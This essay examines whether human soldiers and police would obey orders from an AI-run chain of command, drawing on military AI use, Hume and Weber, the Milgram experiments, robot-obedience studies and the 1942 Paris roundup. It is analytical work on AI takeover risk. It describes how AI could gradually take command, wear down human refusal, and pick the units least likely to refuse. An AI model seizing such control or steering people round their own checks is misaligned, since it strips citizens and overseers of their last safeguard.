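# Would human soldiers and police obey an AI-run chain of command?

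## What is an AI-run chain of command, and why would refusal matter?

A chain of command is the line of authority that carries orders from the head of a government to the soldiers and police who carry them out. In an AI-run chain of command, AI systems make the decisions that those people carry out, whether or not a human formally signs them. The state's army, police, paramilitaries and security services would still consist of human beings, who sometimes refuse orders. Some political writers have treated the possibility of refusal as a limit on any government, however despotic. Others have thought that people with jobs, wages and settled habits would keep working for whoever, or whatever, came to control the offices above them.

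### How an order reaches a patrol

Suppose a head of government wants to keep a demonstration away from parliament. He tells the interior or defence minister, who directs a police chief or a general. That officer's staff decides to stop the crowd at the river bridges. A general would then assign a district of the city to a brigade of several thousand soldiers. The brigade assigns three bridges to one of its battalions, which assigns one of them to a company. A sergeant in that company tells his patrol to stand on the north bank from six o'clock and let nobody cross. A police chain is usually shorter but works in much the same way.

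Each headquarters on this route writes a new order for the units below it. Three members of a brigade staff in the American 101st Airborne Division describe the procedure in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy. The staff follows seven planning steps to turn guidance from the headquarters above into an order that others can execute. It should use only a third of the available time, so that the units below have the rest for their own planning. The German sociologist Max Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, considered this layering, in which higher offices supervise lower ones, characteristic of modern administration in general.

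A soldier deals mainly with the rank above his own. A sergeant knows his lieutenant's voice, and perhaps a little about what the battalion commander intends, but he does not see who wrote the plan at division or what the minister said. If software made the decisions at those higher levels, the same lieutenant could still brief him in the same format. But every headquarters between the minister and the sergeant also contains officers who read the order, rewrite it and could object to it. If software did the rewriting, fewer officers would read the order and be able to object.

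Refusal means not carrying out an order, whether openly or by delay, evasion or deliberate poor performance. A sergeant who tells his lieutenant that he will not close the bridge refuses openly. If he arrives two hours late, or lets people across whenever nobody is checking, he is shirking, or refusing covertly by appearing to obey while doing little or nothing. Defection occurs when members of a government's coercive forces withdraw their support from it, and it ranges from shirking and public criticism to desertion and changing sides. In a coup, soldiers or officials illegally try to seize the leadership of the state.

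American military ethics favours open refusal. Army doctrine tells officers to reject orders that are illegal, unethical or immoral. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, a law review article, would narrow this to orders that are illegal or manifestly unethical, and would require the officer to report his refusal to his superiors at once and risk punishment. Rulers may have more trouble with hidden refusal. Weber's *Bureaucracy* describes how Frederick the Great's angry decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia failed because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. Their shirking kept peasants in bondage, so refusal does not always serve the governed.

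### Four arrangements

AI can enter such a chain in four ways, which differ in how much a human still decides.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the human above it does | Is the chain AI-run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Proposes plans or targets | Chooses, changes or rejects them | No, as long as the choice is real |
| Drafting | Writes the order | Signs it | Only where signing has become a formality |
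| Direct tasking | Sends instructions straight to soldiers or police | Holds the post in name | Yes |
| Open command | Commands in its own name | No human stands above it | Yes |

Recommendation and drafting both exist today, at least in American forces. Targeting software such as the Pentagon's Maven is an example of recommendation, as is COA-GPT, an experimental planning program from the Army Research Laboratory. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, COA-GPT is meant to cut the time it takes to plan a course of action from days or hours to seconds.

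AI drafting has gone further into ordinary staff work. In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, the division's chief logistics officer says her team uses AI to write first drafts of operation orders, which saves about five days of preparation. During a training rotation, the brigade staff from the 101st Airborne used AI tools to produce three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each, which they say is much faster than most brigades manage. In a two-week exercise that Small Wars Journal describes, 61 students played the staff of another division with an AI agent that used the same doctrine and operational documents as they did.

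These accounts come from participants and the army's own press service, and the hours saved don't indicate how closely the signing officer read the draft. The brigade staff argue that speed improved human judgement by giving the commander time to think. That is plausible if the commander uses the time to think, but one under pressure to issue the next order might not.

The US military uses AI mostly in offices. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI site, reached 1.5 million users in six months. But *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, December 2025) said AI's effect on front-line soldiers and their commanders was "still taking shape".

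Under direct tasking, the patrol would get its orders much as a courier gets jobs from a delivery app. A message would give the bridge, the hour and the instruction, and no lieutenant would brief anyone. Nichols mentions machines commanding people only as proposals, including a 2000 paper on a "machine commander" and a British officer's suggestion that the army promote a robot to corporal, with humans under it. He instead recommends making AI agents subordinate to human commanders who own every authority and every risk, because software, unlike a person, does not become answerable for a post it holds. He also notes that AI ability is uneven. One recent model solved a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task.

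An army could still move a long way towards AI command without adopting either arrangement in which the AI commands people directly. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a planning program fills a commander's screen, unasked, with strike orders, new air defence assignments and a notice to NATO. She can decline, but her staff are waiting and the program's plan is the only finished one. In Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that an AI system makes determinations before a human decides, and that the human may not know about them. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tells Salon that discussion has shifted from a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, to a human "on the loop", who supervises and may step in. A chain of command could gradually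 become AI-run in this way while humans still sign every order.

### The argument that human forces are a check

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how the few govern the many, when the many could always overpower them. He concluded that all rulers, even despots, have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

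Hume anticipated the objection that pay and fear could secure obedience on their own. He argued that neither can be the original source of a ruler's power. Nobody expects wages from a man who has no authority, and a tyrant can physically overpower only a few people, so anyone who fears him really fears the others they presume will obey him. In Hume's view, guards obey because they believe that the present government serves them as well as any likely successor would and that it has a right to rule.

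An AI system at the head of a state would depend on its guards as Hume's emperor did, for as long as they were human. Without machines to fight for it, it would have no physical strength at all. But the beliefs Hume lists concern the government as a whole, so a guard can hold them without examining any particular order or knowing who wrote it. Hume's argument establishes that rulers depend on their guards, but not how often guards would take advantage of that dependence.

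*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to AI. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. Those institutions include the state's coercive forces, which the paper says tie a government to human values in two ways. A government that antagonises its forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, risks that they will overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as organisations or as individuals.

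Overthrow needs many participants, and their willingness to join depends on how they have been treated over time. It does little to protect a minority from which the forces do not recruit. Refusing an order takes only one soldier, but his refusal changes little if the next man carries it out. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both overthrow and refusal by automating the forces. They also describe politicians who nominally decide but rely on AI to tell them what to enact, how to word it and what the law is. An AI-run chain of command combines that kind of government with human soldiers, so overthrow and refusal both remain at least physically possible.

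In February 2026, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, what would keep AI from becoming a tool of authoritarian takeover inside a democracy. Amodei answered that constitutional protections in the military depend on the idea that there are "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons would not necessarily preserve those protections (quoted in Salon). As "we hope" indicates, he was assuming that people would refuse. He returned to the subject in March, warning that a single person might command a massive army of drones (Business Today, 2026). Amodei was a party to a dispute over such weapons, since Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons (Scientific American).

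Amodei had in mind machines that replace soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues at length that even dictators rely on other people today, and that AI forces loyal to one leader would end that reliance. Nobody would then be left to refuse, while in an AI-run chain of command, soldiers and police keep their posts but take orders from AI. Their ability to refuse is a check only if they would use it. This danger could also come sooner than replacement, because software is already drafting orders, whereas Forethought concedes that robots able to match people at every task still need significant technical progress.

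### The claim that routine would carry compliance along

Weber thought that an impersonal bureaucracy works easily for anybody who knows how to gain control of it. An enemy occupying a territory, he wrote, need only replace the top officials, and the rest will work as before because that is in everyone's vital interest, especially the enemy's. Bismarck had made his ministerial colleagues wholly dependent on him, but to his surprise they carried on undismayed after he resigned. Weber thought this happens because officials depend on their posts for a living, each does a small part of the work, and normally only those at the very top can start or stop the organization. He believed that the same habit of obedience lets a commander reassemble a scattered army unit.

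Hume came close to this view himself in *Of the Origin of Government*, where he wrote that men "once accustomed to obedience, never think of departing from that path". The two essays are compatible, since the guards' opinion may consist largely of habit.

Applied to AI, the claim is that people in the chain would not notice the change, and would not resist it if they did. Soldiers can recognize an occupation by its foreign uniforms, but a general who has stopped reading the drafts he signs looks the same to his subordinates. It is also unclear whether soldiers could recognize the orders they ought to refuse. Ghiotto (2025), writing in a New York University law journal, argues that American service members lack the tools to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, even in the extreme case of a president who orders commandos to kill his rival, because the president could supply a legal justification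 that makes the order look lawful. Soldiers may also obey unlawful orders from human commanders. Lawfare, an American legal publication, devoted a podcast episode to why the US military followed an order for a second strike that legal analysts call clearly unlawful.

Weber's examples only weakly support so large a conclusion. Bismarck's ministers went on serving the same state under the same crown, which is very different from serving a machine. Frederick's officials, by Weber's own account, defeated an absolute king. But Weber's explanation of that defeat gives reason to doubt that officials could do the same to an AI. He thought that a ruler facing trained officials is an amateur facing experts. An AI system that had read every file would not be an amateur, and officials would find it harder to pass off shirking as technical difficulty.

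The two positions predict different behaviour, so evidence could test them. If routine is enough to secure obedience, people should follow a machine's instructions about as readily as a person's, police should keep making arrests after their country's rulers change, and officers should approve software's output with little checking. If human forces are a real check, soldiers should refuse at recognisable points, such as an order to fire on their own countrymen, and in large enough numbers to stop the operation. Daniels makes a small prediction in line with the second position, telling Salon that soldiers who do not trust a tool will not use it.

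The reason for a refusal also matters. Soldiers who object to the act itself would presumably refuse it from an AI as well, so refusal would be a check on shocking orders whoever gave them. But if soldiers refuse because they doubt the commander's right to command, a human signature on the order might be enough to settle that doubt. Refusal would be the weakest check on a government that seldom needs shocking orders and relies on thousands of detentions, evictions and bridge closures, each of them ordinary and signed. We can learn more about that case from how police and clerks have behaved under new rulers than from armies that refused to shoot.

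## Do people obey a machine as they obey a person?

If routine is enough to secure obedience, it should matter little whether an order comes from a person or a machine. Psychologists have tested this with robots and animated figures on screens. Most borrowed their method from Stanley Milgram, who studied obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Milgram always had a human in command, but he varied that person's location and standing, and who else was in the room. His results give some idea of what a machine would lack as a commander and what it could gain by taking over an official post.

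### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963) described the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Forty men from New Haven and nearby towns, including postal clerks, salesmen and labourers, volunteered for what they were told was a study of memory. Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then tested him on word pairs and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, 15 volts stronger each time. The panel's thirty switches were labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and beyond, ending at 450 volts, but the learner received no shocks.

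When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with four set prods, always in the same order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The teacher kept his $4.50 whatever happened, so the experimenter could neither reward nor punish him.

Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went to the end of the shock scale, even though the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards fell silent. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted that at most 3 people in 100 would do so. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. In a later version, Milgram had the learner mention a heart condition and, from 150 volts onwards, shout to be let out. Again 26 of 40 went to the end, and researchers usually treat this version as the baseline.

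### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked his handwritten data sheets and pooled 21 of the versions. Of the 740 people in those versions, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts, so most disobeyed at some point. The counts in the table come from *Meta-Milgram*, except the one for the version in which two experimenters disagree.

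| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in the next room, experimenter present | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| An ordinary man urges higher shocks | 4 of 20 (20%) |
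| An ordinary man does so after the experimenter puts him in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 (3%) |

The telephone version is closest to direct tasking, in which an AI would send instructions straight to a patrol. Once the experimenter had left the room and was giving orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 men obeyed fully. Some of the others gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were raising the level, which none of them had done while he was watching. When a man refused, the experimenter could often get him to start again by returning to the room. An AI could not return in person, but it might have cameras and location data, which would make this kind of cheating harder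 to hide than it was over the telephone in 1962.

In Milgram's experiments, the closest condition to a machine giving orders used recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 people obeyed to the end. Nine did so when the experimenter gave orders by telephone, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The versions with an ordinary man in command tested the effect of status rather than distance. In one, the experimenter was called away without mentioning shock levels. An actor posing as another volunteer then proposed, as his own idea, raising the shock one step for each mistake. Only 4 of 20 teachers went along with this to the end. When the actor tried to give the shocks himself, five of the 16 who had refused physically intervened. But when the experimenter put the actor in charge before leaving, 11 of 20 obeyed him. Nick Haslam and colleagues attribute the low figure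 in the first version more to the lack of direction from the experimenter than to the actor's low status. If they are right, a person with no authority of his own can gain a good deal of it by being appointed.

Milgram also dressed two experimenters alike and, at 150 volts, had one tell the teacher to stop and the other tell him to go on. Eighteen of the twenty teachers stopped at that point, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock. Some tried to find out which experimenter was in charge. Scientific American also reports that nobody reached 450 volts in this version, while *Meta-Milgram* records that 4 of 20 did, based on a second part of the session. By either count, open disagreement between the experimenters stopped far more teachers than the learner's protests did.

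Refusal by other teachers had almost as large an effect. Two actors posing as teachers sat beside the real one, and one quit at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 real teachers then went on to the end. A few said afterwards that they hadn't thought of stopping until the others did, though most denied being influenced. Encouragement to obey had much less effect, with 29 of 40 obeying when two actors pressed them to. Soldiers in a group may therefore be more dangerous to a commander than the same soldiers would be individually. But Milgram's actors had been told to refuse, whereas in a real platoon somebody has to refuse first without knowing whether anyone will follow.

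Most people in a coercive force never commit violence themselves. They drive vans, type up lists or stand at cordons. In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants did a supporting task while an actor pressed the shock switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Milgram thought any competent manager of a destructive organisation could assign the violence to the most callous people and give everyone else supporting tasks. An AI that assigned the work could presumably do the same, with better records of who had hesitated before.

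When participants chose the shock level themselves, 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum, and most never went beyond the learner's first sign of discomfort. The orders produced the cruelty, and a person or machine has to keep giving them for it to continue.

### Did the teachers believe the shocks were real?

If many participants thought the learner was acting, they had no reason to stop, and the famous 65% overstates how many people would hurt a stranger on command. Milgram maintained that, with few exceptions, his first participants believed the shocks were real. On average, they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 out of 14. Nick Haslam and colleagues are less sure, citing apparent scepticism among many participants and Milgram's own notes, which suggest that people found some versions hard to take seriously. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went well beyond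 the four prods in Milgram's published procedure, so participants faced more pressure than it implies.

Participants' later accounts cannot settle whether they believed the shocks in Milgram's experiment were real. One woman trembled through her session and told the interviewer that she had died a little each time she pressed the button. Months later she wrote that her educated mind had never believed in the shocks. Milgram thought she was protecting her self-image, which is plausible, but a researcher could dismiss any inconvenient answer the same way.

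Participants' doubts that the shocks were real explain the differences between versions less easily than they explain the headline figure. Milgram admitted that the staging was most strained when an ordinary man took over from the experimenter, so more people should have seen through that version. If doubters simply play along, obedience should have risen, but it fell to 20%. The comparisons between versions are therefore safer to use than the headline figure, and they are also what matters for a change of commander.

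The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoids the problem by using real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) reports that of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested, only 27 (about 3%) disobeyed her orders, 21 of them for the victim's sake. Unlike a soldier firing into a crowd, her volunteers knew they were in a university experiment and may well have trusted her not to let anyone come to harm.

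### Three explanations, and what each predicts for an AI commander

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the agentic state. A person who enters a hierarchy stops acting for his own purposes and comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. He concentrates on doing the job properly and leaves the responsibility with whoever gave the order. One man, who had served in the military, went to 450 volts with the experimenter on the telephone, though he had come to believe that the learner was dead. He said later that he would have been less nervous with the experimenter in the room, because the responsibility would not have felt like his. He compared the experience to following a lieutenant.

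Caspar has found that when people give shocks under orders rather than by choice, they have a weaker sense of agency, meaning the feeling that they are the author of their actions. They also feel less responsibility, less guilt and less empathy with the victim's pain. Caspar compared orders with free choice in the same kind of task, so these findings don't depend on what people say about themselves long after the event. They don't show that a weaker sense of agency made anyone obey.

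The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue that people obey when they identify with a cause and with the leader who represents it. They call this engaged followership, and they reject the idea that people who obey have stopped thinking for themselves. On this account, Milgram's teachers went on because they believed in science, and they stopped when the learner's claim on them as a fellow citizen became stronger. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) point out that people tended to stop where the learner protested most, notably at 150 volts, so they must have been paying attention to him.

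They also emphasise the fourth prod. The first three are requests or reasons, and only "You have no other choice" is plainly an order. The teacher refused nearly every time the experimenter used it. He had already resisted three prods by then, which might be enough to explain the refusal. But Burger, Girgis and Manning, in work that FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* summarises, also found that people complied less as the prods became more forceful. Haslam and Reicher conclude that the experimenter treats the teacher as a partner when he makes a request and becomes his opponent when he gives an order.

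Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They reply that a polite request from a professor is an order to anyone who feels subordinate to him. They add that the fourth prod failed because it broke a promise that participants could leave at any time. Milgram's published procedure records a weaker assurance, that the men would keep their fee whatever happened, so this part of the reply is less convincing than the rest. In any case, the argument about prods applies poorly to an army, because a recruit has agreed to take orders and does not take one as a sign that the partnership is over.

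Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. *Shock Treatment* restaged the experiment with 14 professional actors, who played invented characters without knowing what the study involved. The more a participant identified with the experimenter rather than the learner, the stronger the shocks he gave. But the sample was small, and the participants were in character. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told participants that an unpleasant online task served either neuroscience or social science, expecting them to work harder for neuroscience, which sounds more like real science. They found this in their first two studies but not in the third. As evidence against the theory, Grzyb and Dolinski cite an experiment in which a supposed memory study for a marketing firm produced as much obedience as one for science. They also note that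 experts who read a description of Milgram's baseline judged that teachers would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. By Haslam and Reicher's reasoning, the baseline should then have produced mass refusal.

People may obey for a simpler reason, which is that they want to avoid a confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski find this explanation promising, and Milgram partly anticipated it. To stop, a participant had to tell a serious experimenter to his face that he was doing something wrong. On average, 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without such a confrontation, compared with 55% where they could not.

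The three explanations of obedience make different predictions about an AI commander. Milgram thought obedience depends on relative position in a hierarchy. When he replaced his experimenter with a softer man and his learner with a tougher-looking one, 20 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock, which he regarded as little change. On his view, soldiers should obey an AI commander about as readily as a human one. For Haslam and Reicher, obedience would depend on what the soldiers think the AI is for. If they believed in its war, they would obey and show initiative, and the AI would get further by giving reasons than by issuing commands. If they saw it as a usurper, they would side with the people in front of them. The third explanation is that people obey mainly to avoid an awkward confrontation. In that case, soldiers should obey an AI less than a human officer, because nobody need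 be embarrassed to ignore a message on a screen.

These predictions differ mainly when an AI gives soldiers orders directly. If an AI drafts the order and a lieutenant reads it out, the soldier is still in his own unit, knows the superior giving the order, and would have to refuse him in person. All three explanations therefore predict that soldiers would obey about as readily as they obey the lieutenant today.

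### Experiments with machines in charge

A group at the University of Manitoba tested obedience with a boring task instead of a cruel one. They asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, changing the ending from jpg to png. In the group's first experiment, the batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and the volunteers did not know how many there would be. Whenever someone wanted to stop, the experimenter used prods modelled on Milgram's. In the results that Geiskkovitch and colleagues published in 2016, 86% of people continued to the end for a human experimenter and 46% for Nao, a small humanoid robot. The figure was 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a machine resembling a computer server, so a human shape seems to have made little difference. In the first experiment, people had also protested more often and sooner when the robot gave the orders than when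 a person did.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) reports a similar comparison that included military cadets. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images with a human or robot coach beside them. They could ask at any time to move on to a test, and the first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising. The researchers measured how long people worked between their first and fifth requests. Sixty civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach, and for just under 10 with either Nao or a converted robot vacuum cleaner. Ninety-one people from the US Air Force Academy continued for 27.6 minutes with a human and for between 8 and 11 with robots. A robot about six feet tall kept them working no longer than the small ones did.

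The cadets obeyed a person for longer than the civilians did, but obeyed robots for about the same time. That would make sense if military training teaches obedience to people of rank rather than obedience in general. But Haring and colleagues did not test the difference between the two samples statistically, and each sample had a different human coach. The academy's coach was a fourth-year cadet, while most of the participants there were in their first year. The cadets may have obeyed her for longer because she was senior to them, a status the robots were not given.

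The robots still got a good deal of compliance. People who had said they were finished continued for around ten minutes because one of the robots, a modified vacuum cleaner, asked them to. They also worked as accurately for the robots as for the human and showed no sign of shirking, though the task was harmless and gave them little reason to shirk. Several complained that the coach's feedback was useless. The human coach followed the same script, but Haring and colleagues suggest that ordinary social pressure compensated for the poor feedback in her case.

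Three Polish psychologists, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, repeated Milgram's experiment on obeying orders to hurt someone, with a robot in the professor's place. According to *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, an article from the Polish Press Agency's science service, 20 people took orders from the robot and 20 from a human professor. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed every switch. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

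This is the only one of these experiments in which a machine ordered people to cause pain, and it found no difference: two of the twenty people in each group refused. But with so few people and refusals, the study could easily have missed a true gap of twenty percentage points. For ethical reasons it also ended at the tenth switch, 150 volts, which is about where Milgram's teachers began to refuse in numbers. If nearly everyone obeys anybody up to that point, the experiment can't show whether people would stop obeying a robot sooner than a person at higher voltages.

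Results from other experiments are also mixed. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) had either an animated figure or a human on a video call tell people to do up to 18 embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed the whole list in both conditions. One possible reason is that the human was also on a screen, without the advantage of being in the room. The civilians in Haring's study tended to carry on longer for a coach in the room than for one on video, which gives this explanation some support, but the effect was small.

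Agrawal and Williams (2018) stationed a robot as a guard at the exit of a building, and about 60% of people followed its instructions, though no one had told them it had the authority to give any. People who complied thought the robot was less aggressive than people who refused did. In an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat (2021), a robot was better at persuading people to change their answers when it acted as a fellow participant than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. Both results suggest that people may comply less with a domineering machine, as Haslam and Reicher would expect.

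Lanz and colleagues found that employees follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less than from a human one. Their result points the opposite way from the Polish one. Their study is also closer to an AI-run chain of command, because the employee has to judge whether an instruction is wrong without hearing a victim scream in the next room.

These experiments suggest that a machine probably gets less obedience than a person who is present and asks for the same thing, but probably gets some. In the two larger sets of experiments, the robots got about a third to a half as much obedience as the human did. But the robots spoke from scripts. Haring's human and robot coaches both stayed silent when a participant asked something the script did not cover. Milgram's experimenter argued back, often at length, and a current AI system could do so too. If reasons work better than bare commands,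 these robots are a poor guide to what such a system could get people to do.

### From volunteers to soldiers

Milgram's volunteers could go home, but a soldier who refuses an order may lose his pay, his freedom or, in some armies, his life. He would therefore probably obey more often than a volunteer, whether a person or an AI is in command. An AI could threaten the same penalties but, like Hume's tyrant, it would need other people to carry them out.

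Other differences could make soldiers less likely to obey than Milgram's teachers. Each teacher was alone with a stranger for under an hour, and the shocks rose in small steps of 15 volts. Some psychologists attribute much of the teachers' obedience to surprise. Soldiers live together and can discuss in advance what they may have to do. They might agree to refuse, and most of Milgram's teachers stopped when two others refused. But soldiers might equally get used to the work. A one-hour experiment can't show which would happen. The reserve policemen who carried out mass shootings in occupied Poland are better evidence.

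Obedience also depends on who the victim is. When the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher, only 3 of 20 teachers continued to the highest shock. Grzyb and Dolinski tested a much weaker tie by having some participants teach the learner for eight minutes before the shocks began. In that group 77.5% went to 150 volts, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. That difference could be chance, but the experimenter also had to prod the first group more often, and this second difference was statistically significant. Police ordered to clear their own street know the residents, so they may be less willing to obey than a unit from another province, and an AI choosing which unit to send could take that into account. Fear can counteract sympathy, however. Milgram's learner was strapped to a chair, but a crowd can throw stones, which gives a frightened soldier a reason to obey that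 the teachers didn't have.

None of the machine experiments described here involved ordering soldiers to harm anyone. Haring's cadets looked at radar pictures. They came from a profession that takes obedience seriously, but no regulation required them to keep practising for a robot, and no one would have charged them with an offence for stopping. An officer would not present an AI's instructions to his company as optional in this way.

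These people were also probably not obeying the robot alone, because each robot got its authority from the institution that had put it there. In Haring's study, a human experimenter introduced the robot as the participants' coach and then left the room. The Polish robot had the backing of a university, which had recruited the volunteers and would presumably be responsible for any injury. Milgram noticed that his ordinary man, too, was giving orders inside a laboratory that somebody else had set up.

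The institution needn't be impressive. Milgram rented a sparsely furnished office in the industrial city of Bridgeport and posed as a research firm with no visible link to Yale. Some participants wondered whether the firm was legitimate, but 19 of 40 still went to 450 volts. Nick Haslam and colleagues find no reliable effect of the setting after accounting for other differences between versions of the experiment.

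In an AI-run chain of command, the state would lend the AI its authority by supplying the uniforms, the pay, the officers who pass on the orders, and an appointment signed by someone authorized to make it. This resembles the version of the experiment in which the experimenter put an ordinary man in charge before leaving, and more than half of the participants obeyed him. An AI that had openly pushed its government aside, and could name nobody who had appointed it, would be closer to the man who just announced that he had a good system. One of Milgram's participants lifted that man out of his chair, threw him into a corner and kept him there until he promised to give no more shocks.

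## What do police do when a state's rulers change and their jobs do not?

Weber wrote that an enemy who occupies a country need only replace its top officials for the rest to go on working. Germany tried something close to this in western Europe from 1940. It lacked the staff and money to run France, Belgium and the Netherlands directly, so it put supervisors over each country and left daily business to the existing civil service. In Poland, by contrast, the Germans pushed the native authorities aside, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network for Holocaust research. The western occupations are among the closest historical cases to a chain of command in which only the top has changed. Policemen in Paris and Amsterdam kept their stations, ranks and wages, and in 1942 the new rulers wanted them to arrest Jews.

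### The Paris round-up of July 1942

André Tulard, an official at the Paris Prefecture of Police, compiled a file of Communists under the Third Republic, the democratic regime that fell in 1940. In September 1940 a German ordinance required Jews in the occupied part of France to register, and Tulard built a card index of them for the same prefecture.

In early July 1942 Karl Oberg, who commanded the SS and German police in France, offered the French police more autonomy if they helped with deportations. Marshal Philippe Pétain's French government, based in Vichy, accepted on condition that the police arrested only foreign and stateless Jews. On 7 July the SS officer Theodor Dannecker met Tulard and other French officials to settle the details. According to the historian Serge Klarsfeld's account, reproduced on the history website PHDN, they agreed that clerks would pull the cards for people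 of certain nationalities and ages, sort them by neighbourhood and pass them to the local police stations. They started from a maximum of 28,000 people and, after deducting the old and the sick, expected 22,000 arrests.

Emile Hennequin, director of the municipal police, drew up the instructions. Rayski (2012), in *16 et 17 juillet 1942 La rafle du Vélodrome d'Hiver*, prints long extracts from his circular of 13 July. Hennequin told his superintendents plainly that the "Occupying Authorities" had decided on the arrests, but the order reached them as a numbered circular from their own director. Each arrest team would consist of two policemen, normally one in uniform and one in plain clothes. They were to work as fast as possible, without needless words or comment, and not to discuss whether an arrest was justified. Superintendents would settle doubtful cases. A clerk would write each prisoner's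 destination on the back of the card, and the stations would keep the cards of absent people for another attempt.

The teams began knocking on doors at four in the morning on 16 July. Rayski puts the number of police at about 4,000, and Yad Vashem's *Vel d'Hiv Roundup* puts it at some 4,500. Chemins de mémoire's *Les grandes rafles de juifs en France*, a French government page, counts 9,000 French public servants of all kinds. The city's transport company supplied fifty buses and their drivers. No German soldiers took part. Headquarters had counted 6,587 arrests by half past ten and 11,363 by late afternoon. When the operation ended at one o'clock on 17 July, the police had arrested 12,884 people, 4,051 of them children. They took most of the families to the Vélodrome d'Hiver, an indoor cycling arena, where there was almost no food or water. The Germans deported nearly all of these people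 within two months, and about 100 survived.

Hennequin's teams carried 27,391 cards, which named adults and noted any children. The police arrested 8,833 adults, or 32% of that number. Including the arrested children raises the figure to almost half, but this is misleading because children did not have their own cards. The historian Laurent Joly found that about 2,500 cards were useless because they named men already in internment camps. The clerks had failed to check one file against another (APHG's *Errements administratifs* reprints the passage). In CNRS News' *The Vel d'Hiv Roundup* (2022), Joly puts the number of people targeted at 35,000, including children. On that basis the police caught 37%.

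### Warnings and evasion

At eight o'clock on the first morning of the operation, police headquarters noted that many men had left home the evening before. Klarsfeld, in *French Children of the Holocaust*, attributes this to rumours from individual policemen and from the Jewish Communist resistance. Two days later Heinz Röthke of the Gestapo complained that many of the stateless Jews had known of the operation and hidden. These reports are valuable because their writers had no reason to flatter the French police, whereas policemen accused of collaboration after the war had a strong motive to say they had warned people.

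Yad Vashem France's *Désobéir pour sauver* (2020) credits police warnings with saving thousands. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Vélodrome d'Hiver (Vél d'Hiv) Roundup* describes one policeman, Théophile Larue, who warned his Jewish neighbours, the Lictensztajns, then arranged their escape to the south and got them false papers. But many families who heard a warning assumed the police would take only men, as in earlier round-ups. Women and children often stayed at home, and the police arrested nearly twice as many women as men.

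Police disobedience accounts for only part of the shortfall. Some people on the cards had already left for the unoccupied south. Rayski, who had led the Jewish section of a Communist resistance organisation, estimates that about 10,000 people escaped the round-up itself, and he gives most of the credit to their own courage and to the Parisians who hid them. The police also had to ask concierges who lived where, because tenants' names were not on the doors. Some concierges falsely said that a family had gone, while others urged the police to search again.

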